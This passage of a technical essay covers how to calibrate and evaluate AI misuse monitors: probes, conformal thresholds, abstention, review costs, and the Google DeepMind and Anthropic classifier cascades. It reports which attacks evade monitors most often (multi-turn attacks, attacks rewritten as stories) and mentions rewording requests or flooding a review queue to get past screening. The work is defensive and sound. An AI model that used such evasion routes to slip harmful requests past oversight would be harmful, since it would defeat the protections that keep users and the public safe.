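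His test on high-stakes requests is harder to interpret. At the 5% threshold, a word-based monitor detected 38%, a probe detected 50%, and the two combined detected the 64% mentioned earlier. But each threshold was the highest of 69 calibration scores, and the actual false-flag rates ranged from 0.3% to 1.0%, so some of the difference may be luck. At the 10% threshold, the probe detected slightly less than the word-based monitor. In the agent test with planted instructions, using activations did not improve on a strong text monitor.

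Prompted large language models can also do better than probes. In the high-stakes study by McKenzie and colleagues, they reached 55% against the probes' 43%. Those probes had trained only on synthetic requests. When the researchers added training examples from the same sources as the test requests, the probes' AUROC rose above that of the best prompted language model, and as few as 32 examples made a clear difference. If the company has a few dozen labelled requests from its own users, adding them to the training set may therefore improve detection more than a better pooling rule would. The company would need to keep those requests out of the calibration set.

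## Adding a second threshold so that the monitor can abstain

A request that scores below the flag threshold may still be harmful. At a 1% false-flag rate, even the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested missed more than half of the high-stakes requests. Rather than treat every unflagged request as safe, a company can set a second, lower threshold, clear only the requests that score below it, and abstain on those between the two thresholds.

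The clear threshold limits the false-clear rate, which is the share of harmful cases that the monitor clears. Only harmful cases count towards this rate, so the company needs harmful examples to calibrate the threshold.

### Calibrating each threshold on its own class

Class-conditional conformal prediction, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction, runs the split conformal procedure separately for each label. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a medical classifier that should be 95% accurate both for patients with cancer and for patients without it. A monitor can use a different error limit for each label. Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable false-flag rate and $\beta$ the highest acceptable false-clear rate.

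The flag threshold $t_F$ comes from harmless scores, exactly as before. For the clear threshold, the company scores $n_1$ harmful cases that it didn't use in training, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the $m$-th smallest as $t_C$, where

$$m=\lfloor (n_1+1)\beta\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. A new case can be cleared only if it scores strictly below $t_C$. If the new case is harmful and exchangeable with the calibration cases, it does so only by landing in one of the lowest $m$ of $n_1+1$ positions, which has probability at most $m/(n_1+1)\le\beta$. This is the one-threshold proof turned upside down.

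In the earlier example, 19 harmless requests and a 10% limit gave a flag threshold of 0.61. Suppose the company also has 19 harmful requests, whose three lowest scores are 0.18, 0.33 and 0.40, and accepts a 10% false-clear rate. Then $m=\lfloor 20\times0.1\rfloor=2$, so the clear threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.33. The screen clears a request that scores 0.20, flags one that scores 0.70, and abstains on one that scores 0.50.

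The minimum sample sizes are the same as for flagging, but harmful examples are harder to find. With fewer harmful examples than the minimum (19 for a 5% false-clear rate on average), $m$ is zero and the monitor can't clear anything. To be 95% confident that both limits hold for the specific thresholds it has computed, the company can allow a 2.5% chance of failure for each limit. It then needs at least 368 harmless cases for a 1% limit on false flags and at least 72 harmful cases for a 5% limit on false clearances.

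### The four prediction sets

In conformal terms, the monitor builds a set of plausible labels for each request. The label "harmless" goes into the set if the score is at most $t_F$, and "harmful" goes in if the score is at least $t_C$. With two labels, four sets are possible:

| Prediction set | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | at most $t_F$ and below $t_C$ | Clear |
| Harmful only | above $t_F$ and at least $t_C$ | Flag |
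| Both | from $t_C$ to $t_F$ | Abstain |
| Neither | above $t_F$ but below $t_C$ | Abstain |

The monitor can flag a harmless request only if the set leaves out "harmless", and it can clear a harmful one only if the set leaves out "harmful". Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmless})\le\Pr(S>t_F\mid\text{harmless})\le\alpha,$$

$$\Pr(\text{clear}\mid\text{harmful})\le\Pr(S<t_C\mid\text{harmful})\le\beta.$$

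Neither bound depends on how common harm is, because each one looks at a single class.

The empty set occurs only if the clear threshold is above the flag threshold, so that some scores are too high for a typical harmless request and too low for a typical harmful one. This happens when the score separates the two classes better than the limits require. The company doesn't have to abstain on these cases, because both bounds still hold if it picks any single cutoff between the two thresholds, flags everything above it and clears everything else. It may prefer to abstain, though, if it suspects that such requests are unlike anything in the calibration data.

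A developer can also train for this structure directly. In *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020) learn a separate region for each label and abstain on cases that fall between the regions. Each region is made as large as possible while including few cases with other labels. The regions can overlap, but if the target error rate is $\varepsilon$, resolving the overlap reduces coverage by at most $2\varepsilon$.

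### How much the monitor abstains

Once the score and the two limits are fixed, the company has no further choice about how often the monitor abstains. For example, suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0, harmful scores follow one with mean $d$, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The company allows 1% false flags and 5% false clearances, and 2% of requests are harmful. With plenty of calibration data, the thresholds are

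$$t_F=2.33,\qquad t_C=d-1.64.$$

At $d=2$, the screen flags requests above 2.33 and clears those below 0.36. About 35% of harmless requests and 58% of harmful ones fall in between, so it abstains on $0.98\times35\%+0.02\times58\%\approx36\%$ of all requests. The results for other values of $d$ are as follows.

| $d$ | AUROC | Clear below | Flag above | Harmless requests cleared | Harmful requests flagged | Abstention rate |
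|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | −0.64 | 2.33 | 26% | 9% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 2.33 | 64% | 37% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.36 | 2.33 | 91% | 75% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 2.36 | 2.33 | 99% | 95% | 0.1% |

The gap between the thresholds is $3.97-d$ wide, so it closes just before $d$ reaches 4. At $d=4$, the remaining 0.1% are empty sets, and a single cutoff of 2.34 would meet both limits without any abstention.

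Looser limits also narrow the gap. At $d=2$, allowing 10% false clearances instead of 5% reduces the abstention rate from 36% to 23%, while allowing 5% false flags instead of 1% reduces it to 31%. More calibration data makes the thresholds more reliable but doesn't bring them closer together. If the company can't accept looser limits and can't review 36% of requests, it needs a better score.

Few abstentions are harmful requests that the screen nearly flagged. At $d=2$, the screen abstains on about 3,560 of 10,000 requests, and only about 116 of those are harmful. A reviewer would find harm in roughly one of every 31 requests passed on, barely more than in the traffic as a whole.

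### Why one pooled threshold fails rare harm

Ordinary conformal prediction computes a single threshold from all the calibration cases, harmful and harmless together. Each case's score is typically one minus the classifier's estimated probability of the true label. A new case's set then contains every label whose estimated probability is high enough to meet the threshold. This guarantees that, say, 95% of all sets contain the true label.

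If only 2% of requests are harmful, however, the sets could leave out "harmful" for every harmful request and still contain the correct label 98% of the time. This is likely because the classifier learns that harm is rare and so assigns a low probability of harm even to harmful requests.

In the normal example with $d=2$, suppose the classifier's probabilities are exactly right and the company sets a pooled threshold for 95% set coverage. The sets contain the true label for 97% of harmless requests but only 2% of harmful ones. The screen clears 45% of the harmful requests, flags 2%, and returns an empty set for the rest. Perfect calibration doesn't prevent this because the 95% coverage is averaged over both classes.

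Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, measured the same failure on computer-generated passport photographs. They checked each photo against 14 requirements, such as open eyes and a uniform background, and aimed for 90% set coverage for each. The pooled method reached about 90% overall, but its sets contained the true label for only 37% of the photos with posterisation, a fault in which smooth colours turn into flat bands. The 37% is an average over ten splits of the data.

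In the main split, 69 of 925 photos (7.5%) had this fault, so the sets could have missed all of them without using up the 10% allowance. With class-conditional thresholds, average set coverage for faulty photos was between 89% and 92% on all 14 requirements. Coverage in individual splits ranged from 60% to 100%, partly because some faults had only about a dozen calibration examples.

### The error rate among verdicts

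Class-conditional thresholds still don't limit the share of verdicts that are wrong. At $d=2$, 98 of every 10,000 requests are false flags and about 74 are true ones, so 57% of flags are false even though the false-flag rate is exactly 1%. Overall selective risk is only 1.7%, because correct clearances make up most of the verdicts.

With a worse score, even the overall share of wrong verdicts rises. If the scores are pure noise, the screen flags 1% of each class, clears 5%, and abstains on 94%. The screen meets both limits, but 18% of its verdicts are wrong.

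The pooled method has a similar weakness because it limits wrong verdicts as a share of all cases, including those on which the monitor abstains. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use this kind of limit to decide when a language model should say "I don't know". They point out that a model that always abstains has zero loss, so they also try to keep abstention low.

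Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, apply such a limit to a system that checks whether an AI agent's software tool is the one it claims to be. If the probability of deciding and being wrong is at most $\delta$, they note, the error rate among decisions is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{\Pr(\text{decide})}.$$

A monitor with a 5% limit that decides only 10% of cases could therefore be wrong in half of its verdicts.

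An example from Gangrade and colleagues shows how these error rates differ. A case has a feature $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it belongs to class 1 with probability $x$. If wrong verdicts may make up at most 1% of all cases, the best rule decides only when $x$ is below 0.1 or above 0.9. Wrong verdicts then make up 1% of all cases and 1% of each class, but 5% of the verdicts given, because the rule decides only 20% of cases.

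### Procedures that limit selective risk

To limit errors in the cases where the monitor gives a verdict, the company needs a calibration set with the same share of harmful cases as its real traffic. If that share changes, the limit is no longer guaranteed.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a threshold search based on the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. If a threshold leads to $v$ verdicts on the calibration cases, $e$ of them wrong, the upper bound on its selective risk is

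$$\hat R^{+}=\sup\{r:\Pr(\mathrm{Binomial}(v,r)\le e)\ge\delta\}.$$

The search starts at a strict threshold, where the monitor decides few cases, and loosens it step by step until the bound first exceeds the target. The last threshold before that has a selective risk no higher than the target with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the cases are independent draws from the same distribution as future traffic.

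This search needs no correction for trying many thresholds, because their order is fixed. To end up with a bad threshold, the search would have to accept the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The search can't start at the strictest threshold, because with only a few verdicts the bound is high even if all of them are right, and the search would stop immediately. For a 5% target and $\delta=5\%$, the starting threshold has to yield at least 59 verdicts without an error, and the company should choose it before looking at the calibration data.

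Selection with guaranteed risk (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a similar bound with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidate thresholds. The method divides $\delta$ by the number of steps to account for the search. With 1,000 calibration cases, the search takes ten steps, so each step uses $\delta=0.5\%$, and a threshold needs 104 error-free verdicts instead of 59 to meet a 5% target.

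For a monitor, such a bound should usually apply to flags alone, because the many correct clearances can keep the overall error rate low even when many flags are false. In the table of 10,000 requests at the start, 98 of 258 flags were false. If the company had fixed the flag threshold beforehand, it could be 95% confident that at most about 43% of future flags will be false.

Conformal selection limits the false share of flags without an estimate of how common harm is. The monitor waits until it has a batch of $M$ cases, computes their conformal p-values from harmless calibration scores, and sorts them from lowest to highest. It then flags the $r$ cases with the lowest p-values, where $r$ is the largest number for which

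$$p_{(r)}\le\frac{q\,r}{M}$$

and $q$ is the target. The idea is that at most about $M\,p_{(r)}$ harmless cases should have p-values this low, and the rule keeps that number below a share $q$ of the flags. Statisticians know this rule as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that it remains valid when all the p-values come from one calibration set, as long as the harmless cases are independent draws from one distribution.

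In the normal example with $d=3$ and a 20% target, the rule would flag about 149 of 10,000 requests, 29 of them harmless, and catch 60% of harmful requests. At $d=2$ it would flag about 24 requests and catch 10% of the harmful ones. The guarantee holds on average over batches, not for each batch, and it doesn't limit false clearances. The monitor also has to wait for the full batch before giving verdicts, which suits an overnight review of agent logs better than a chat assistant.

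Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, instead select the cases in which the model is confident and then apply conformal risk control to those. Selection can break exchangeability. If the company computes the selection threshold from calibration cases alone, a new case that passes isn't exchangeable with the calibration cases that passed, because only the calibration cases were used to set the threshold. The company can avoid this by computing the threshold from the calibration cases and the new case together, which treats them all alike but means repeating the calculation for every new case. It could also fix the selection rule on separate data.

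With a two-label monitor, though, a selected case can still get a set containing both labels, which counts as correct under this guarantee but gives no verdict. If many selected cases get both labels, the error rate among actual verdicts can be well above the target.

### A judge that searches the web before abstaining

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested a system that runs a second check before it abstains. A language model judges whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct, without access to the right answer. If the entropy of its verdict (how evenly it divides its probability between "true" and "false") is below one threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt, and runs the judge again. It accepts the new verdict if the entropy is below a second threshold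 and abstains if not.

The experiments used four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters, two models that supplied the answers, and 2,000 questions from each of four data sets. For each combination, the questions were split at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. The average share of accepted verdicts that were wrong stayed at or below the target in every combination.

The table shows coverage for one judge, Qwen3-8B, at a 20% error target. The last column corrects for the search over thresholds.

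| Questions | No web search | Web search | Web search, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The correction matters because the proof covers only a pair of thresholds chosen in advance. In the main experiments, Badshah and colleagues instead tried every pair of entropy values in the calibration data and kept the pair with the highest coverage. With 1,000 calibration questions, there can be up to a million pairs, and the chosen pair's low error rate may be partly due to luck. The corrected version divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs (the Bonferroni correction), which restores the guarantee but cuts coverage on Natural Questions from 82% to 5%.

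They prefer the uncorrected version because its observed error rates stayed within the target. But they report averages over random splits of the same questions, and an average can stay within the target even if more than 5% of individual calibrations exceed it. They are probably right that the correction is far too strict, since neighbouring pairs of thresholds accept almost the same verdicts. A company could avoid most of the loss from the correction by choosing the pair on one set of labelled cases and computing the bound on another. The original proof then applies because the pair is fixed before the test.

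The web results also account for less of the higher coverage than the comparison suggests. Coverage on HotpotQA was 5% with the first prompt, 57% with the second prompt without search results, and 74% with the second prompt and search results. The researchers nevertheless report 7% as the highest coverage of any version without retrieval. The two prompts differ in other ways too, for example in that only the first contains a worked example, so much of the gain may come from the wording.

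Changing the score also made a large difference. Badshah and colleagues fine-tuned the judge to predict whether its own verdicts were right, and used that prediction instead of entropy. At a 10% error target on HotpotQA, this raised coverage from 4% to 44%. A small probe on the judge's activations reached only 2% there, although it did better than entropy on some other combinations. At a 5% target, the entropy score left coverage at or near zero on most data sets, so a company with strict requirements would still send almost everything to a person.

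The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. Another language model decided which answers were correct by comparing them with reference answers. When the researchers instead required answers to match the reference wording exactly, coverage for a larger judge on Natural Questions at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero.

### Conformal triage compared with tuned rules

The passport study compared class-conditional thresholds with abstention rules that have no guarantee. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova started from BioGaze, a program that gives each photo a pass or fail on every requirement. For each requirement, they trained a logistic regression on BioGaze's outputs and used its estimated probability of a fault as the score. The system rejected photos with a clear fault and asked for a new photo when it abstained.

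The class-conditional rule had a limit of 10% for each class. The first tuned rule, which goes back to Chow, abstains if neither label is probable enough. Its cutoff was chosen to give about 10% abstention on the calibration photos. The second has separate thresholds for flagging and clearing. These were chosen to minimise a loss that counts a missed fault as ten times as bad as a false flag, again with about 10% abstention. The results are averages over the 14 requirements and five splits.

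| Rule | False-flag rate | Detection rate | Faults cleared | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioGaze alone | 14.5% | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, no abstention | 4.8% | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Class-conditional conformal | 3.9% | 87.8% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| Chow's rule | 2.7% | 80.0% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| Two tuned thresholds | 1.5% | 79.8% | 4.8% | 7.3% |

Most of the reduction in false flags came from the logistic regression, which cut them by two thirds before any rule abstained. Among the abstaining rules, both tuned ones had fewer false flags than the conformal rule and abstained less often overall. However, they detected about 80% of faults, compared with 88% for the conformal rule, because they abstained on more of the faults. A company that cares more about catching faults straight away might therefore prefer the conformal rule.

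In 27 of 70 cases, tuning found no pair of thresholds that came close enough to 10% abstention, so the second rule fell back on fixed cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6. That rule's low false-flag rate is partly due to these untuned cutoffs.

The conformal rule abstained more often than it needed to. About 6% of its sets were empty and only 4% contained both labels, so crossed thresholds caused more than half of its abstentions. The logistic regression on its own had average error rates below 10% for both classes. If the monitor had used a single cutoff wherever the thresholds crossed, it would have abstained in only about 4% of cases and still kept both guarantees, though its false-flag rate would probably have risen.

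A 10% limit produces empty sets when a score is good and sets with both labels when it is poor, so one shared limit can't suit all 14 scores. This may be why the study found no limit that brought average abstention below about 10%.

In return, the conformal rule lets a passport office choose a limit on cleared faults in advance and write it into its requirements. The tuned rules cleared only 3.9% and 4.8% of faults, well within 10%, but their design did not ensure this. The office can also get a guarantee for a tuned rule by fixing its thresholds, running it on fresh faulty photos, and computing an exact binomial bound on the share it clears. This takes additional labelled data, but it lets the office choose thresholds by cost, as the next section discusses, and still state a maximum error rate.

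Another conformal method in the study, randomised adaptive prediction sets, beat the class-conditional rule on all four measures. It had a false-flag rate of 2.6%, a detection rate of 89.0% and an abstention rate of 7.2%, and it cleared 3.8% of faults. But it guarantees only overall set coverage, so on other data it could fail on the rare class, as the pooled threshold did.

These results have limited application to AI monitors because each photograph was designed to have exactly one fault. A classifier can therefore use evidence of closed eyes to predict that the background is fine. When Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova removed the other requirements' results from the inputs, the logistic regression's false-flag rate rose from 4.8% to 10.7%. When they also removed BioGaze's verdict on the requirement in question, it rose to 40%. Class-conditional set coverage for faults stayed at 90% or above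 each time, but the share of sets with both labels rose from 4% to 10% and then to 55%. As in the normal example, the guarantee still held when the score got worse, but the monitor abstained more often.

The data set also has no photos that meet every requirement, so the study couldn't properly measure how often the whole system would reject a good photo. The closest substitute was 69 photos where the head was too large, a fault that BioGaze doesn't check. The system rejected 68 of them and asked for a new photo for the other. A limit on each of the 14 checks therefore doesn't guarantee the same limit for the photo as a whole.

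The arithmetic of the two thresholds is the same for photographs and chat requests, and a pooled threshold fails a rare class for the same reason in both. The ranking of the rules is less likely to hold for chat requests, because it depends on the scores, on limits of 10% that would be too loose for most AI monitors, and on faults that are mostly more common than serious misuse. People who want harmful answers can also keep rewording a request until the monitor clears it, while the image generator that produced the photos did not adapt its output to pass the check.

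## How much abstention is worth accepting

A monitor that abstains on every request meets any limit on false flags and false clearances, but it is useless. Class-conditional thresholds don't prevent this. When the score was pure noise, they made the screen abstain on 94% of requests while both limits held. The company therefore has to set a penalty for abstention or cap it, and either choice requires knowing what happens to a request after the monitor abstains.

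### Where the abstained requests go

In the opening table of 10,000 requests, the screen abstained on 30 harmful requests and 490 harmless ones. Suppose a stronger model would recognise 24 of the 30 and wrongly block 25 of the 490, while a human reviewer would recognise 27 and wrongly block 5.

| What the company does with them | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
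| Lets them through | 40 of 200 (20%) | 98 of 9,800 (1.0%) |
| Blocks them | 10 (5%) | 588 (6.0%) |
| Sends them to a stronger model | 16 (8%) | 123 (1.3%) |
| Sends them to a person | 13 (6.5%) | 103 (1.1%) |

Letting all abstained requests through, or blocking them all, effectively gives the monitor a single threshold again. If the company lets them through, the clear threshold has no effect on what users get. If it blocks them, the flag threshold has no effect, and the 1% limit on false flags no longer caps how often harmless users are turned away.

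With a second check, the share of harmless requests that the company blocks is

$$F+A_0\,e_0,$$

where $F$ is the false-flag rate, $A_0$ is the share of harmless requests on which the monitor abstains, and $e_0$ is the share of those that the second check blocks. The share of harmful requests answered has the same form, with the false-clear rate in place of $F$. The conformal guarantee covers only $F$. The company also has to measure $e_0$ on abstained requests, because these are harder than average, and a model that wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary traffic may wrongly block far more of them.

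### Chow's rule with unequal costs

Chow's papers treated abstention as a third decision with a cost of its own. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, given its score. Let $c_F$ be the cost of a false flag, $c_M$ the cost of a miss (clearing a harmful request) and $c_R$ the cost of a review, and assume for now that reviewers never err. The expected costs of the three outcomes are

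$$\text{flag: }(1-p)\,c_F,\qquad \text{clear: }p\,c_M,\qquad \text{abstain: }c_R.$$

Flagging costs no more than a review if $(1-p)c_F\le c_R$, and clearing costs no more than a review if $p\,c_M\le c_R$. If the two conditions don't overlap, the cheapest rule is therefore to flag when

$$p\ge 1-\frac{c_R}{c_F},$$

clear when

$$p\le\frac{c_R}{c_M},$$

and abstain in between. With costs of 10 for a false flag, 200 for a miss and 2 for a review, the screen flags requests that are at least 80% likely to be harmful and clears those that are at most 1% likely.

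Abstention never pays if the two cutoffs meet or cross, which happens when $c_R/c_M\ge 1-c_R/c_F$. Solving for the review cost gives

$$c_R\ge\frac{c_F\,c_M}{c_F+c_M}=\frac{10\times200}{210}\approx 9.5.$$

If a review costs more than 9.5, the company should use a single cutoff at $p=c_F/(c_F+c_M)$, or 4.8%. Flagging and clearing both have an expected cost of 9.5 at that probability, and at any other probability one of them costs less than 9.5.

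Reviewer errors can change the rule a lot. If reviewers miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones, abstaining costs $2+0.1\times200\,p+0.01\times10\,(1-p)$. The cutoff for clearing a request rises only from 1% to 1.2%, but the cutoff for flagging falls from 80% to 26%. For a request that is 50% likely to be harmful, flagging costs 5 on average, while abstaining costs about 12, mostly because reviewers miss some harmful requests.

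### Costs compared with error limits

The table compares Chow's rule with conformal thresholds on the earlier example, in which the scores are normally distributed, the two means are 2 standard deviations apart and 2% of requests are harmful. It gives the expected results for 10,000 requests with perfect reviewers. The total costs use unrounded counts.

| Rule | Flag above | Clear below | False flags | Misses | Reviews | Total cost |
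|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 3.64 | 0.65 | 1 | 18 | 2,703 | 8,950 |
| Conformal, limits of 1% and 5% | 2.33 | 0.36 | 98 | 10 | 3,558 | 10,100 |
| Best single cutoff | 1.45 | 1.45 | 723 | 58 | 0 | 18,850 |
| Review everything | – | – | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Abstention roughly halves the cost here. The conformal rule costs 13% more than Chow's because its thresholds were not based on the costs. Its thresholds also imply costs of their own. The probability of harm is 22% at a score of 2.33 and 0.56% at 0.36, so a company that chooses these thresholds and pays 2 for a review is acting as if a false flag cost 2.6 and a miss 358. If those costs look wrong, the thresholds are probably wrong too.

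Unlike conformal thresholds, though, Chow's rule needs correct probabilities. A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests overstates $p$ when harm is rare. If 2% of requests are harmful, an output of 0.8 means the probability of harm is about 7.5%, so the screen would flag the request at an expected cost of 9.2 when review would cost only 2. The probabilities also become inaccurate whenever the share of harmful requests changes, which by itself doesn't affect the conformal limits.

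The company can combine the two rules by flagging a request only if it passes both Chow's cutoff and the conformal threshold. The conformal threshold keeps the false-flag rate within its limit even if the probabilities are wrong. Similarly, the company can clear a request only if both rules would clear it. Bad probabilities then waste money on unnecessary reviews but don't break either limit.

### Risk–coverage curves

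Researchers who don't know the costs often draw a risk–coverage curve instead. They sort the verdicts from most to least confident, lower the confidence threshold one case at a time, and plot the selective risk against the coverage. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage.

The monitor in this table has five cases, and its third and fifth most confident verdicts are wrong. The generalised risk is the number of wrong verdicts divided by the total number of cases, including those on which the monitor abstains. The last column shows what the selective risk would be if the monitor had ranked all its correct verdicts above its wrong ones.

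| Verdicts issued | Latest verdict | Selective risk | Generalised risk | Selective risk, ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Wrong | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | Right | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | Wrong | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | | 19.7% | 16.0% | 13.0% |

The AURC of 19.7% reflects both how often the monitor is wrong and how well its confidence picks out the errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the second by comparing the classifier with one that ranks cases ideally. A classifier that is right 90% of the time could in principle decide 90% of cases without an error, by abstaining on the 10% it would get wrong. The excess AURC is the gap between the real and ideal risk-coverage curves, averaged over all levels of coverage, and is 6.7 percentage points in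 the example. They bound the gap by a sum of terms for unpredictable labels, a model too weak for the task, bad ranking, chance variation and a remainder that includes changes in the data. As with AUROC, rescaling the confidence barely helps.

The fourth row of the table shows a weakness of selective risk, which falls from 33% to 25% because the monitor has issued one more correct verdict, although the earlier mistake remains. The generalised risk stays at 20%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* introduces the area under the generalised risk curve (AUGRC). *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports AUGRC alongside the excess AURC because AUGRC is harder to game. The generalised risk never rises as the threshold gets stricter, which makes it suitable for conformal risk control.

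Adding easy cases to the data set can lower both the selective risk and the generalised risk. If the company added 10,000 greetings such as "hello" to its test set and the screen cleared them all, the selective risk would fall from 1.1% to 0.55% and the generalised risk from 1.1% to 0.54%. The false-flag rate would also fall, from 1% to 0.49%. The detection rate and the false share of flags wouldn't change, because the greetings are neither harmful nor flagged.

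Like selective risk, both areas count a false flag and a miss equally, and they average over levels of coverage that no company would choose. They are useful for comparing scores during development. For a monitor in use, a company should report the results at its actual thresholds: the false-flag rate, the detection rate, the false-clear rate and the share of each class on which the monitor abstains. It should report the false-flag rate separately for difficult harmless requests, such as security questions, and estimate what share of flags would be false at a realistic rate of harm. It should also report the number of reviews per day and the error rates after review, because users and victims experience the errors that remain after review.

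### A fixed number of reviews

A review team can often handle only a limited number of cases a day, whatever each review costs. Without a review, the cheaper of flagging and clearing a request has an expected cost of $\min\{(1-p)c_F,\;p\,c_M\}$. The company therefore prevents the most expected cost by reviewing the requests for which this value is highest.

When Chow's rule sends more requests to review than the team can handle, the company can raise the price of a review in the formula until the expected number fits. In the normal example, 2,703 of 10,000 requests a day would go to review at the true cost of 2. If the team can handle only 500, the company can raise the price to 9, so that the screen flags requests above 1.85, clears those below 1.42 and abstains on about 480. The total cost, with reviews still charged at 2, is about 15,350, compared with 8,950 without the cap and 18,850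 without any reviews. An additional review would save about 7, the difference between the two prices, so the company should consider hiring.

But this rule flags 3.2% of harmless requests. If the company has also promised a false-flag rate of 1%, the flag threshold must stay at 2.33, and the only way to cut the number of reviews is to clear more requests. To get down to 480 reviews, the company would have to raise the clear threshold to about 1.61, which would clear 35% of harmful requests instead of 5%. The false-flag limit and the number of reviews together determine the false-clear rate, just as the two error limits determined the number of reviews earlier.

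The number of abstentions also varies from day to day. Even if requests arrive independently, a screen that averages 480 reviews a day would exceed 500 on about one day in six, and real traffic comes in bursts. The company needs spare review capacity and a rule for the overflow. If it lets the overflow through unreviewed, someone could fill the queue with borderline requests and send a harmful one behind them. Delaying or blocking the overflow is safer, but harmless users would be delayed or blocked too.

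### Google DeepMind's cascade

When the second check is a model, the fixed budget is computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such a cascade in January 2026, on prompts that might ask for help with cyberattacks. A probe using the sliding-window pooling described earlier scored every prompt from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system cleared prompts that scored below one threshold and flagged those that scored above a second, higher one. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the prompts in between, with instructions to look for misuse, and its answer was final.

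The thresholds were chosen using a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false flags on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false flags on harmless security questions. Because the weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, these weights don't mean that a single false flag on ordinary traffic is ten times as bad as a single missed attack.

On this measure, Flash alone had an error of 2.04% and the probe alone 2.64%. These are not the share of prompts that either got wrong, and the separate error rates are more informative:

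| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts, short | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding prompts, very long | Flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | Flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
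| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Applying the stated weights to these nine rates gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the probe, so the paper must combine the rates differently to get its summary figures. Both calculations rank Flash and the probe in the same order.

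Neither classifier is better on every prompt, which explains how a cascade could beat both. The best cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, and sending more prompts to Flash past a certain point made the results worse. The gain depends on which prompts the cascade sends to Flash. If it picked 8% of them at random, the expected error would be about 2.59%, barely better than the probe's.

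The paper's main chart shows 8% of prompts going to Flash at this best point, but an appendix gives about 3%. The paper also describes a cascade that beats Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, that would mean sending about 2% of prompts to Flash, if they are of typical length. Sending 3% would cost about one thirty-third as much as using Flash for everything, and sending 8% would cost about one twelfth as much. All of these are large savings, but a company planning its budget would want to know which one applies.

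The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. Kramár and colleagues plot its error without stating the number, and most of the 95% intervals on the curve overlap. The intervals also measure different things, since the probe's reflect how much the result would change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and picked the best one, while Flash's reflect how much it might change with other test prompts. The researchers drew the curve by varying the thresholds on the test data, so its lowest point may slightly understate the error. They themselves advise caution about the ranking.

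Their method for finding the thresholds is useful for any fixed budget. It starts by sending every prompt to Flash, then gradually hands prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, so that the probe clears the lowest-scoring ones and flags the highest-scoring ones. At each step, it hands over prompts from whichever end adds the least error per call saved. Some budgets fall between two good pairs of thresholds. If one pair sends 3% of prompts to Flash and the next sends 8%, a budget of 5% requires using the first pair for a random 60% of prompts and the second for the rest. This random split has the same weakness against repeated attempts as random tie-breaking, but it is never necessary when using the pair with the lowest error.

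### Anthropic's cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that screens conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the model's activations throughout each exchange, and exchanges that score below the single escalation threshold pass without further checks. The probe can't refuse an exchange by itself. If its score is high, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system refuses if a weighted sum of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier) is high enough.

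For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. So more than 99% of the escalated traffic passed the second check, which would be intolerable if each escalation meant a refusal or took an hour of a specialist's time. If the second check takes few resources, the first threshold can be very loose. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false-flag rate is at most slightly higher than that. Nobody labelled the traffic that passed, so the trial can't be used to estimate the detection rate.

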